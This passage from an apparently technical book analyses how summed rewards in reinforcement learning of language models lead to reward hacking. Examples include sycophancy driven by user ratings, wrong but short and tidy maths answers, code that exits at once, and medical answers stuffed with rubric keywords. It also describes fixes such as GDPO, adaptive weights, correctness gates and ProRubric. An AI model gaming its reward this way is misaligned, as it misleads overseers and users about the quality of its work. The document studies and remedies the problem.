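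Replacing users' ratings with an automated judge does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had selected as likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the model showed 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than when it was trained with rubrics that suppressed the same values. The effect was small, but it came from emphasizing qualities that most developers would want in a chatbot.

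Many users disliked GPT-5, which was less flattering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that they complained it had forgotten their rapport with the chatbot, and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The ratings had apparently measured something people really wanted, which makes the conflict with honesty harder to dismiss as measurement error.

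System cards now cover more of these behaviours separately, though not always sycophancy. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 for it. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. The second measure matters because a model could improve its sycophancy score just by criticizing everything.

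OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced tests for *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Because emotional reliance had its own score, OpenAI could see that GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on it than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, but it reports that 98.1% of the model's responses in simulated conversations complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test. These tests can't replace a sycophancy score, because a chatbot can avoid encouraging dependence and still tell someone that a terrible plan is brilliant.

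## Mathematics training rewarded for correctness, format and brevity

OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights or training curves for its April 2025 update. Researchers who train language models on mathematics problems often publish both, so readers can see how the total reward can rise while its most important component falls.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. An answer earned one point for a correct result, one for putting the reasoning and the result in the right tags, and up to one for length. The length rule was lenient, since answers of up to 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words) got the full point. Beyond that, the length score fell to zero at 3,000 tokens, the most the model could write.

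With equal weights, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The gain came entirely from the format and brevity scores, which together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Answers with the profile (0,1,1), which were wrong but correctly formatted and short, soon dominated the samples. Yuan and colleagues call this loss of information about the separate conditions *reward-profile collapse*.

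The answers also became much shorter than the rule required, probably because a short answer always closes its tags before the limit, which made writing very little the safest way to earn the easy points for format and brevity.

### How GRPO turns totals into updates

The algorithm in that run was GRPO. If a group of answers to one question has total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the *group-relative advantage* of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

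$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gaps between totals.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what this loses in the smallest possible case, with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. Their alternative, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

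$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}.$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the score of answer $i$ on condition $k$. A final step, not shown in the table, rescales the advantages over the whole training batch so that they don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
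| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 1 and 1, from profiles (1,0) and (0,1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under GRPO, an answer that wins on both conditions gets the same push as one that wins on a single condition. GDPO doubles the push, because each condition contributes 0.7071. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$. The examples with four answers below use the population version, which changes the scale but not the ranking.)

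The last row shows the limit of the method. In it, one answer is correct but long and the other is wrong but short. The correct answer gains 0.7071 for correctness and loses 0.7071 for length, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

Larger groups don't remove this problem. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where one reward is (1,1,0) and the other is (0,0,1). They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward separately. But the second list is the first with the 1s and 0s swapped, so the two sets of advantages cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. The same happens whenever two rewards add up to the same total for every answer.

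### What separate normalization repairs

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL*, a paper on image captions, that this holds for graded scores too. If the competing answers stay fixed, an answer's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total score, however that total is divided among the conditions. With separate normalization, the advantage can also depend on how the total is divided.

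It also deals with differences in scale. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward, because GRPO favours whichever reward varies most. In an experiment with two rewards, *Two is better than one* (2026) found that accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalized separately, but gradually fell when the rewards were added together before normalizing.

Normalizing each reward separately can also help when one is harder to earn than another, because it gives more credit for a rare success. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is neither correct nor well formatted. The first three have the same total reward, so GRPO gives them equal credit. With separate normalization, the correct answer gets 0.73 and the well-formatted ones get 0.42 each.

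This advantage disappears once nearly all answers meet the easy conditions. Take the earlier group with three answers at (0,1,1) and one at (1,0,0). The correct answer gains 1.73 for being the only correct one, but loses 1.73 for being the only badly formatted one and another 1.73 for being the only one that is too long. Its advantage is −1.73, the same as under the plain sum.

A high score on one condition can therefore still make up for a low score on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on caregiver agents, makes the same objection about safety. Under GDPO, an agent that scores 8 on its goal but violates a safety rule could have a higher advantage than a safe agent that scores 5.

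Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must call outside programs with the right names and parameters. The model received a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains in accuracy and formatting were smaller, at 1.67 and 0.59 points.

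They also tried the simpler fix of removing the standard deviation from GRPO's formula. With this change, the smaller model reached 29.26% accuracy but never learned the format, scoring 0% on it.

The mathematics training rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached almost the full length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dipped. Accuracy recovered better with GDPO. On AIME, a hard competition, the GDPO model finished at 29.4% accuracy, compared with 23.1% for GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the limit.

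But the untrained model had scored 29.8%. The other two models in the experiment also scored lower on AIME after GDPO training than before it, by 2.3 and 6.8 points. Before training, the three models exceeded the length limit on 71% to 92% of AIME answers, so a designer might accept some loss of accuracy to get shorter answers. The loss was smaller or absent on easier problems.

Results from other researchers are mixed. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, compared GDPO with a plain sum on science questions, using three models and two tests. They reported the share of answers that were both correct and well formatted, so good formatting could not make up for a wrong answer. GDPO did better in three of the six comparisons, once by only 0.2 points, and worse in two. Liang and colleagues argue that normalization still weights rewards implicitly, though they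 were testing a competing method of their own. Verma tried four versions of separate normalization on a search agent, and all four collapsed.

### Smaller weights compared with a gate

A designer who cares most about correctness could give length a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

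They then added a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. On AIME, accuracy was 50.2% with neither GDPO nor the gate, 53.1% with GDPO alone, 53.3% with the gate alone and 57.7% with both. Only the combination beat the untrained model's 55.4%. With GDPO, adding the gate raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, still well below the untrained model's 85.6%. The gate also made the effect of changing the length reward's weight steadier.

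The test has 30 problems, so a 3-point difference amounts to about one problem, even though the model tried each one 16 times. The gate also had less effect on easier tests such as MATH, where GDPO scored 93.9% with or without it.

Part of the reason small weights disappoint is that GRPO can erase them. Suppose none of four answers is correct and only one is short. If brevity has weight $w$, the totals are $w$, 0, 0 and 0, and the short answer's advantage is

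$$\frac{w - w/4}{0.433\,w} \approx 1.73.$$

The weight cancels, so a weight of 0.01 pushes the model towards brevity as hard as a weight of 1. This happens most often on hard questions, where a whole group of answers may be wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same effect in agents that earned an extra reward for prediction. Changing that reward's weight tenfold had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

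In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with weights on this reward from 0.5 down to 0.1. At every weight, the policy eventually gave negative answers almost all the time, and correctness ended at 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone.

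At the lowest weight, with 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers, the collapsed policy would average a total reward of about 0.12, compared with about 0.28 for the policy trained on correctness. Training therefore ended with the policy that had the much lower aggregate reward, most likely because of the rescaling. The same weights did no harm with the larger Qwen3-4B, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

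GDPO normalizes each reward before weighting it, then rescales across the whole batch, so a small weight doesn't cancel within a group. But smaller weights also made little difference when Liu and colleagues tested GDPO, which they attribute to the difference in difficulty between the two conditions.

### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues propose a method called Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which keeps the weighted sum but recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each of the $K$ conditions it tracks a running average score $\mu_i$, the variability $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ as the mean of the averages, it computes

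$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \quad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i),$$

where $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$ is a smooth function that is always positive, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ control how strongly the method reacts. The first factor is large if a condition lags behind the others, the second if its score is unstable, and the third if it has stopped improving or is getting worse. The weight is

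$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}.$$

The scores at step 40 of the failed run show how strong the correction can be. Accuracy was 0.09, and format and length averaged about 0.94. If these were the running averages and were not changing, the default settings would give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.06 each. A correct but untidy, long answer would then earn 2.87, and a wrong but tidy, short answer would earn 0.13.

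The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, each out of 100.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | "Overall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Before training | 8.49 | 19.93 | 68.51 | 32.31 |
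| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Equal | 15.87 | 97.80 | 97.80 | 70.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Adaptive | 18.60 | 97.19 | 97.12 | 70.97 |

With Qwen3-4B, training with equal weights reduced accuracy by about a third, while training with adaptive weights raised it above the starting point. But the policy trained with equal weights has the higher score in the paper's "Overall" column, 75.35 to 66.75. That column is the unweighted average of the other three, so high scores for format and brevity can offset low accuracy in evaluation, the same compensation that caused the loss of accuracy in training. An earlier adaptive method had the highest Overall score, 80.74, although its accuracy was 51.15, lower than the untrained model's.

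The repaired policy did worse on the easy conditions. On AIME, only 43% of its answers had the right format, because the model often reached the token limit before closing its tags. Anyone who needs well-formatted answers might reasonably prefer a different trade-off.

Equal weights had a different effect on DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose average accuracy nearly doubled, although its AIME accuracy fell from 0.62% to zero. This model had not yet learned to follow instructions and may have had less accuracy to lose. The risk of equal weighting therefore depends on the model.

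The effect of equal weights also depends on the algorithm. PPO is an older method that uses a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B reached 54.34% accuracy under PPO and 52.54% under GDPO. Both results are far above GRPO's 37.53% but slightly below the untrained model's accuracy. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.79% with PPO and 57.24% with GDPO.

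Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which gave 45.92% accuracy. But with these weights, a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 1.5 points, the same as a wrong answer that meets both. The result therefore doesn't show how well a fixed sum would have done if it scored every correct answer above every wrong one.

Most of these figures come from single runs. The 60.72% is also the highest accuracy among the settings Yuan and colleagues tried. The lowest was 54.45%, well above the accuracy with equal weights but slightly below that of the untrained model.

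Adaptive weights made less difference when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly improve together. They raised the average for Qwen3-4B from 78.92 to 79.50. They helped more with questions that required citations, where finding a relevant passage is easier than answering from it. In one case, the retrieved text named Rob Davies as the answer, but the model wrote a fluent, cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry without mentioning him.

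### A model of easy and hard rewards

Li and colleagues ask when adding two valid rewards leads training to the wrong behaviour. In their simplified model, a policy chooses among three behaviours. One earns nothing. The *easy* behaviour, such as giving a bare guess, always earns the brevity reward and is also correct with probability $\eta$. The *intended* behaviour, such as working through the problem, is both correct and short with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is long and has probability $\rho$ of being correct.

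Li and colleagues call $\eta$ the *compatibility* of the rewards and $\rho$ the *primary success rate*. Under a plain sum, the expected rewards are

$$\text{easy: } 1 + \eta, \qquad \text{intended: } 2\eta + (1-\eta)\rho.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the easy behaviour earns 1.10 and the intended one earns 1.01. The easy behaviour earns more, despite being correct only 10% of the time compared with 91% for the intended one, because it is certain to be brief, while correctness is never certain. The difference in reward is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1.

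They prove in Theorem 1 that GRPO's average update then drives the probability of the easy behaviour to 1 from any starting point. This holds for every rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives more reward for meeting one condition than for meeting neither, and never gives less for meeting both than for meeting one. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of the intended behaviour and a 5% chance of the easy one. The intended behaviour becomes more likely at first, but the easy one then replaces it.

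The proof concerns idealized training dynamics on one question. It uses the expected update, which leaves out the randomness of sampling, and it omits some standard safeguards, such as the penalty for moving far from the original model.

A more important restriction is that the success rates are fixed and no behaviour is reliably both correct and short. Real training can raise success rates and produce better behaviours. Under GDPO, for instance, Liu and colleagues' smallest mathematics model learned to keep over 99% of its MATH answers within the 4,000-token limit, and its accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.2%. That limit left room for the model to work through the problems.

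The theorem also doesn't imply that the easy behaviour is always harmful. Its accuracy is lower by $(1-\eta)\rho$, which is 81 percentage points in the example but less than 5 if $\eta = 0.95$.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), makes one reward the anchor and pays for the others only when an answer satisfies it. If $R_P$ is the anchor and $R_A$ the other reward, the combined reward is

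$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one 0.5, and a correct and short one 1. In the example above, the easy behaviour now earns 0.10 on average and the intended one about 0.51. Under the same idealizations, a second theorem shows that training converges to the intended behaviour as long as $\rho$ and $\lambda$ are positive.

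Apart from scale, this is the ordinary gate on correctness, but Li and colleagues add a new procedure for choosing the anchor. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the reward that changes the model least. They reason that a model exploiting a reward usually starts producing text it almost never produced before. With this procedure, they picked correctness in every experiment.

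Li and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a small change doesn't prove a reward is trustworthy. For example, a format check that the model already passes almost every time would hardly change the model, so the procedure could make format the anchor. Designers usually know which condition matters most and can choose the anchor themselves.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B with one reward for correctness and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. *Pass@4* is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

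| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Conjunction | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Each reward normalized (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

TAG scored 0.581 and the plain sum 0.220. In one example with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the models were asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The model trained on the sum replied only "1", which is wrong, while the model trained with TAG gave a few lines of working and the right answer, 4.

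TAG scored about 5 points lower on pass@4 than training on correctness alone, but its answers were 44% shorter. In a programming test with a second reward for programs that finish almost at once, training on the plain sum of the rewards led Qwen3-1.7B to write programs that exited immediately and solved nothing. TAG avoided this and scored 0.335, close to the 0.325 from correctness alone.

The conjunction failed even though it gives no reward for wrong answers, and the last column suggests why. Bare guesses were both correct and short about 20% of the time, compared with 12% for the model trained only on correctness. Because the conjunction gives no credit for correct but long answers, guessing earned more reward than working through the problem. TAG gives those answers half credit, which let the model learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later. The same concern applies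 to medical checklists that require every criterion to be met at once.

### A search agent with five rewards

The search agent Verma trained had a similar problem outside mathematics. Its reward added scores for correctness and *grounding* (using words from the retrieved text), then subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. A wrong answer could still receive the grounding score and avoid all three penalties.

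At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers exactly matched the reference. By step 1,000, exact matches had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure was at 88%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with very long outputs. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma fixed this with the gradual gate on correctness described earlier. An agent trained on correctness alone, without the four behaviour scores, searched far too often and collapsed at around step 600. An agent trained on all five scores without the gate did not collapse, but did worse than the gated one.

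The exact accuracies are uncertain. Two later evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved this difference, which is larger than the fall during the failed run. Tests that removed individual scores were also incomplete when the book came out. The results are therefore better evidence that the gate helps than of how much it helps.

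### What each repair changes

Three small groups of answers show that the repairs address different faults. Each profile in the table lists correctness, format and brevity, in that order. The adaptive weights come from the calculation above for step 40, and the normalized figures omit GDPO's final rescaling.

| Group of four answers | Advantage of | Plain sum | Each reward normalized | Adaptive weights | Gate on correctness |
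|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (1,0,0), three (0,1,1) | the correct answer | −1.7 | −1.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| One (0,1,1), three (0,0,0) | the tidy, short answer | +1.7 | +3.5 | +1.7 | 0 |
| One (1,1,1), three (1,0,0) | the perfect answer | +1.7 | +3.5 | +1.7 | +1.7 |

Normalization separates cases that GRPO merges and keeps a reward from dominating just because of its scale. With equal weights, it doesn't prioritize correctness, so it can't fix the first group. It makes the second group worse because it rewards the wrong answer twice.

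Adaptive weights fix the first group by giving more weight to whichever condition lags behind. In these experiments that was correctness, the condition the designers cared about most. If format had been the hardest to learn, the same formula would have favoured format. In the second group, where no answer is correct, GRPO's rescaling cancels the effect of the small weights, so the tidy, wrong answer is still reinforced at full strength.

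Only the gate removes that push, and it still encourages tidiness and brevity among correct answers. On problems that a model almost never solves, the gate can't help until a designer adds easier questions or partial credit. The gate also depends entirely on its correctness check. In these mathematics experiments the check covered only the final answer, so a right answer with unsound reasoning would also pass.

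## Medical answers graded by weighted checklists

Medical questions rarely have a single known answer that a correctness gate could check. If a parent writes that their baby has a fever, the right advice depends on the baby's age and other symptoms, and a good reply also tells the parent clearly what to do. Developers often grade such replies against a rubric, with a language model as the judge.

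*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether each criterion holds, and a formula adds up the weights. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score. Most developers use the explicit version. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the judge says it holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is the normalized weighted sum

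$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and a total below zero counts as zero. Dividing the total by the sum of the positive weights puts long and short checklists on the same scale.

One training question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing concrete warning signs that need urgent care earns 10 points, and restating that the pain followed a car accident earns 8. A response that mentions the accident but leaves out the warning signs scores only 2 points lower than one that does the reverse, which is less than 1% of the total.

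The written weights don't fully determine how much each criterion counts, either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give graded scores. Suppose a judge scores responses that meet criterion A 20 points higher, on average, than those that don't, but separates responses on criterion B by only 5 points. With equal weights, A then has four times the influence of B. Correcting this imbalance with the true labels made the rankings worse. With one judge and dataset, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching the scores on a criterion the judge can barely assess also stretches the judge's errors.

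### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures how training on such a sum affects medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics. A small language model, Doubao-mini, judged the responses during training, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged them for the final evaluation. The reported results are averages over three training runs.

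The evaluation used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *Rubric coverage*, the number papers usually report, is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. The coverage criteria resemble the training checklists, while the appropriateness criteria are held-out in the sense used earlier.

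Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B's appropriateness score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early; in a repeat of the 4B experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

After training, the model wrote answers about four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, neither of which rewards breadth. One requires the reply to convey enough urgency without alarming the parent, and any emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts them from seeking care. The other requires the reply to ask for the missing facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation.

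The fall also appears when the evaluation uses no rubric. Two language models compared answers without seeing one. In pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the untrained model's answer about 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so about 94% of the time.

### Testing other explanations

Long answers, a biased judge, too much training or poor data could each have caused the fall. The researchers tested each explanation while keeping the criteria fixed. They also ran a test in which they changed only the combining rule.

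| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
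| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't prove that length is harmless. But the grouped criteria produced much longer answers than the half-length run, and those answers scored almost 8 points higher, so length can't be the main difference between those two rewards.

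The choice of evaluation judge barely changed the ranking. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order, but gave them all much lower scores (33.7 for the untrained model and 14.4 after training on the sum).

A weak KL penalty for moving away from the original model lowered coverage without improving appropriateness. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

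To test the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers that came with RubricHub, without using a reward, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so using a rubric to pick among a few good answers seems harmless, unlike optimizing the same kind of score for hundreds of steps.

Reweighting didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. However, if all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have carried only about 38% of the available points, so a response could easily make up for missing one. The test is therefore weak evidence about sums in which critical criteria outweigh everything else, as they do with the 4-2-1 weights in the introductory example.

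The clearest evidence comes from the runs that changed only the combining rule. In one, the researchers sorted the original criteria into a few groups without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. Asking the judge for one overall score recovered more, 10.7 points, without a strict conjunction. Giving partial credit for each group also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the researchers don't claim that a strict conjunction is the better rule. None of these alternatives adds up separate points for separate criteria.

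### Reading the incentive before training

The problem in the reward is visible without training anything. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them to mimic what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed. The figures are in hundredths of the maximum reward.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
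| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, adding a term such as "whiplash" to an answer raises its score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowers it by less than 1. Doing both probably raises the score by about 6 points. A developer could cheaply run this test on any rubric before paying for a training run.

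It also shows a weakness in the repairs. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming an item but didn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice, probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that advice, so deleting it couldn't lower that group's score any further. Even under ProRubric, the paper's own method, deleting the advice lowers the score by about as much as naming an item raises it.

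### Why a conjunction changes the incentive

Take a group of three equally weighted criteria. A policy meets the first two, which are routine reminders, with probabilities $p_1 = p_2 = 0.9$, and meets the third, a difficult triage decision, with probability $p_3 = 0.2$. If the criteria hold independently, the expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}] = \frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{and}}] = p_1p_2p_3.$$

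The incentive to improve a criterion is the derivative of the expected reward with respect to its probability. For the sum, this is 1/3 for every criterion. For the conjunction, it is the probability that the *other* criteria hold:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{and}}]}{\partial p_1} = p_2p_3 = 0.18, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{and}}]}{\partial p_2} = p_1p_3 = 0.18, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{and}}]}{\partial p_3} = p_1p_2 = 0.81.$$

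Under the sum, a policy gains as much from making a reminder slightly more reliable as from an equal improvement in triage, and the reminder is far easier to learn. A typical medical checklist has around thirty criteria, so the policy can nearly always find another easy one to improve. Under the conjunction, improving the triage decision raises the reward 4.5 times as much as the same improvement in a reminder, because the group usually fails on triage.

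The same formula shows that a conjunction stops working when its conditions are rarely met. If all three probabilities are 0.2, each derivative is only 0.04, and the policy meets all three conditions 0.8% of the time. In a sample of eight answers, there is then a 94% chance that none earns a reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. When the researchers merged each entire checklist into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the samples. Appropriateness was no lower, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. The conjunction of correctness and brevity failed in mathematics for a related reason.

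The independence assumption is unrealistic, since criteria about one answer often hold or fail together. The derivation also describes only the reward, not its effect on training. It suggests that policies trained on a conjunction should complete nearly finished groups first. Policies trained on the conjunction and policies trained on the weighted sum both did this, so the observation doesn't confirm the explanation.

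### Failure clauses and trade-offs between groups

ProRubric, short for protocol-level rubrics, applies the conjunction to groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training and rewrites each group as a short description. If $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$ (for a fault, when it avoids it), the intended reward is

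$$R_{\text{groups}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{g} W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i.$$

Here $W_g$ is the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in group $g$, and $W$ is the same sum for the whole checklist. In practice, the judge reads the description and returns a single yes or no for the group, rather than separate verdicts that are then multiplied.

A conjunction enforces only what its criteria cover, and no criterion prohibited burying the key decision or adding a needless scan. Each description therefore ends with a *failure clause*, which names conditions that remove all credit for the group, whatever else the response contains. With an ordinary penalty, the policy could regain the lost points by adding more material.

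For the car accident question, ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). Because the reward adds the groups together, points from one can still make up for points missed in another. A response that misses the emergency but satisfies the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The group about possible causes is worth twice as much as the one about the emergency only because its original criteria had more total weight.

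The emergency group shows a drawback of strict grading. A response fails the group if it omits the advice to seek urgent care, but also if it omits advice not to eat or drink before being examined. A reply that sends the user straight to hospital but leaves out the second piece of advice loses all 59 points. Failing a doubtful criterion also forfeits the whole group's points, and automatically generated rubrics contain some very doubtful criteria. One RubricHub checklist about a children's elbow injury requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each. ProRubric's rewriting step can soften such demands, but its automatic checks confirm only that every criterion has a group, not that the medical content is right.

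Other methods keep more of the checklist's structure. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, marks some criteria as non-negotiable and gives a whole category a penalty score if the agent violates one. It then takes a weighted average across categories, so here too a high score in one category can offset a low score in another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) draws a graph of how the criteria depend on one another and uses it to adjust their scores. For example, a response might earn less for explaining a drug's dosage if it recommended the wrong drug.

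### How good the repaired model is

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Its reply about the feverish baby had 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But its appropriateness score is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper presents this as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers leave out much of what the rubrics ask for. The blind judges disagreed about which model was better overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

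The failure clauses seem to contribute little. Removing most of them lowered the appropriateness score by 2.3 points, about the same as the difference between training runs.

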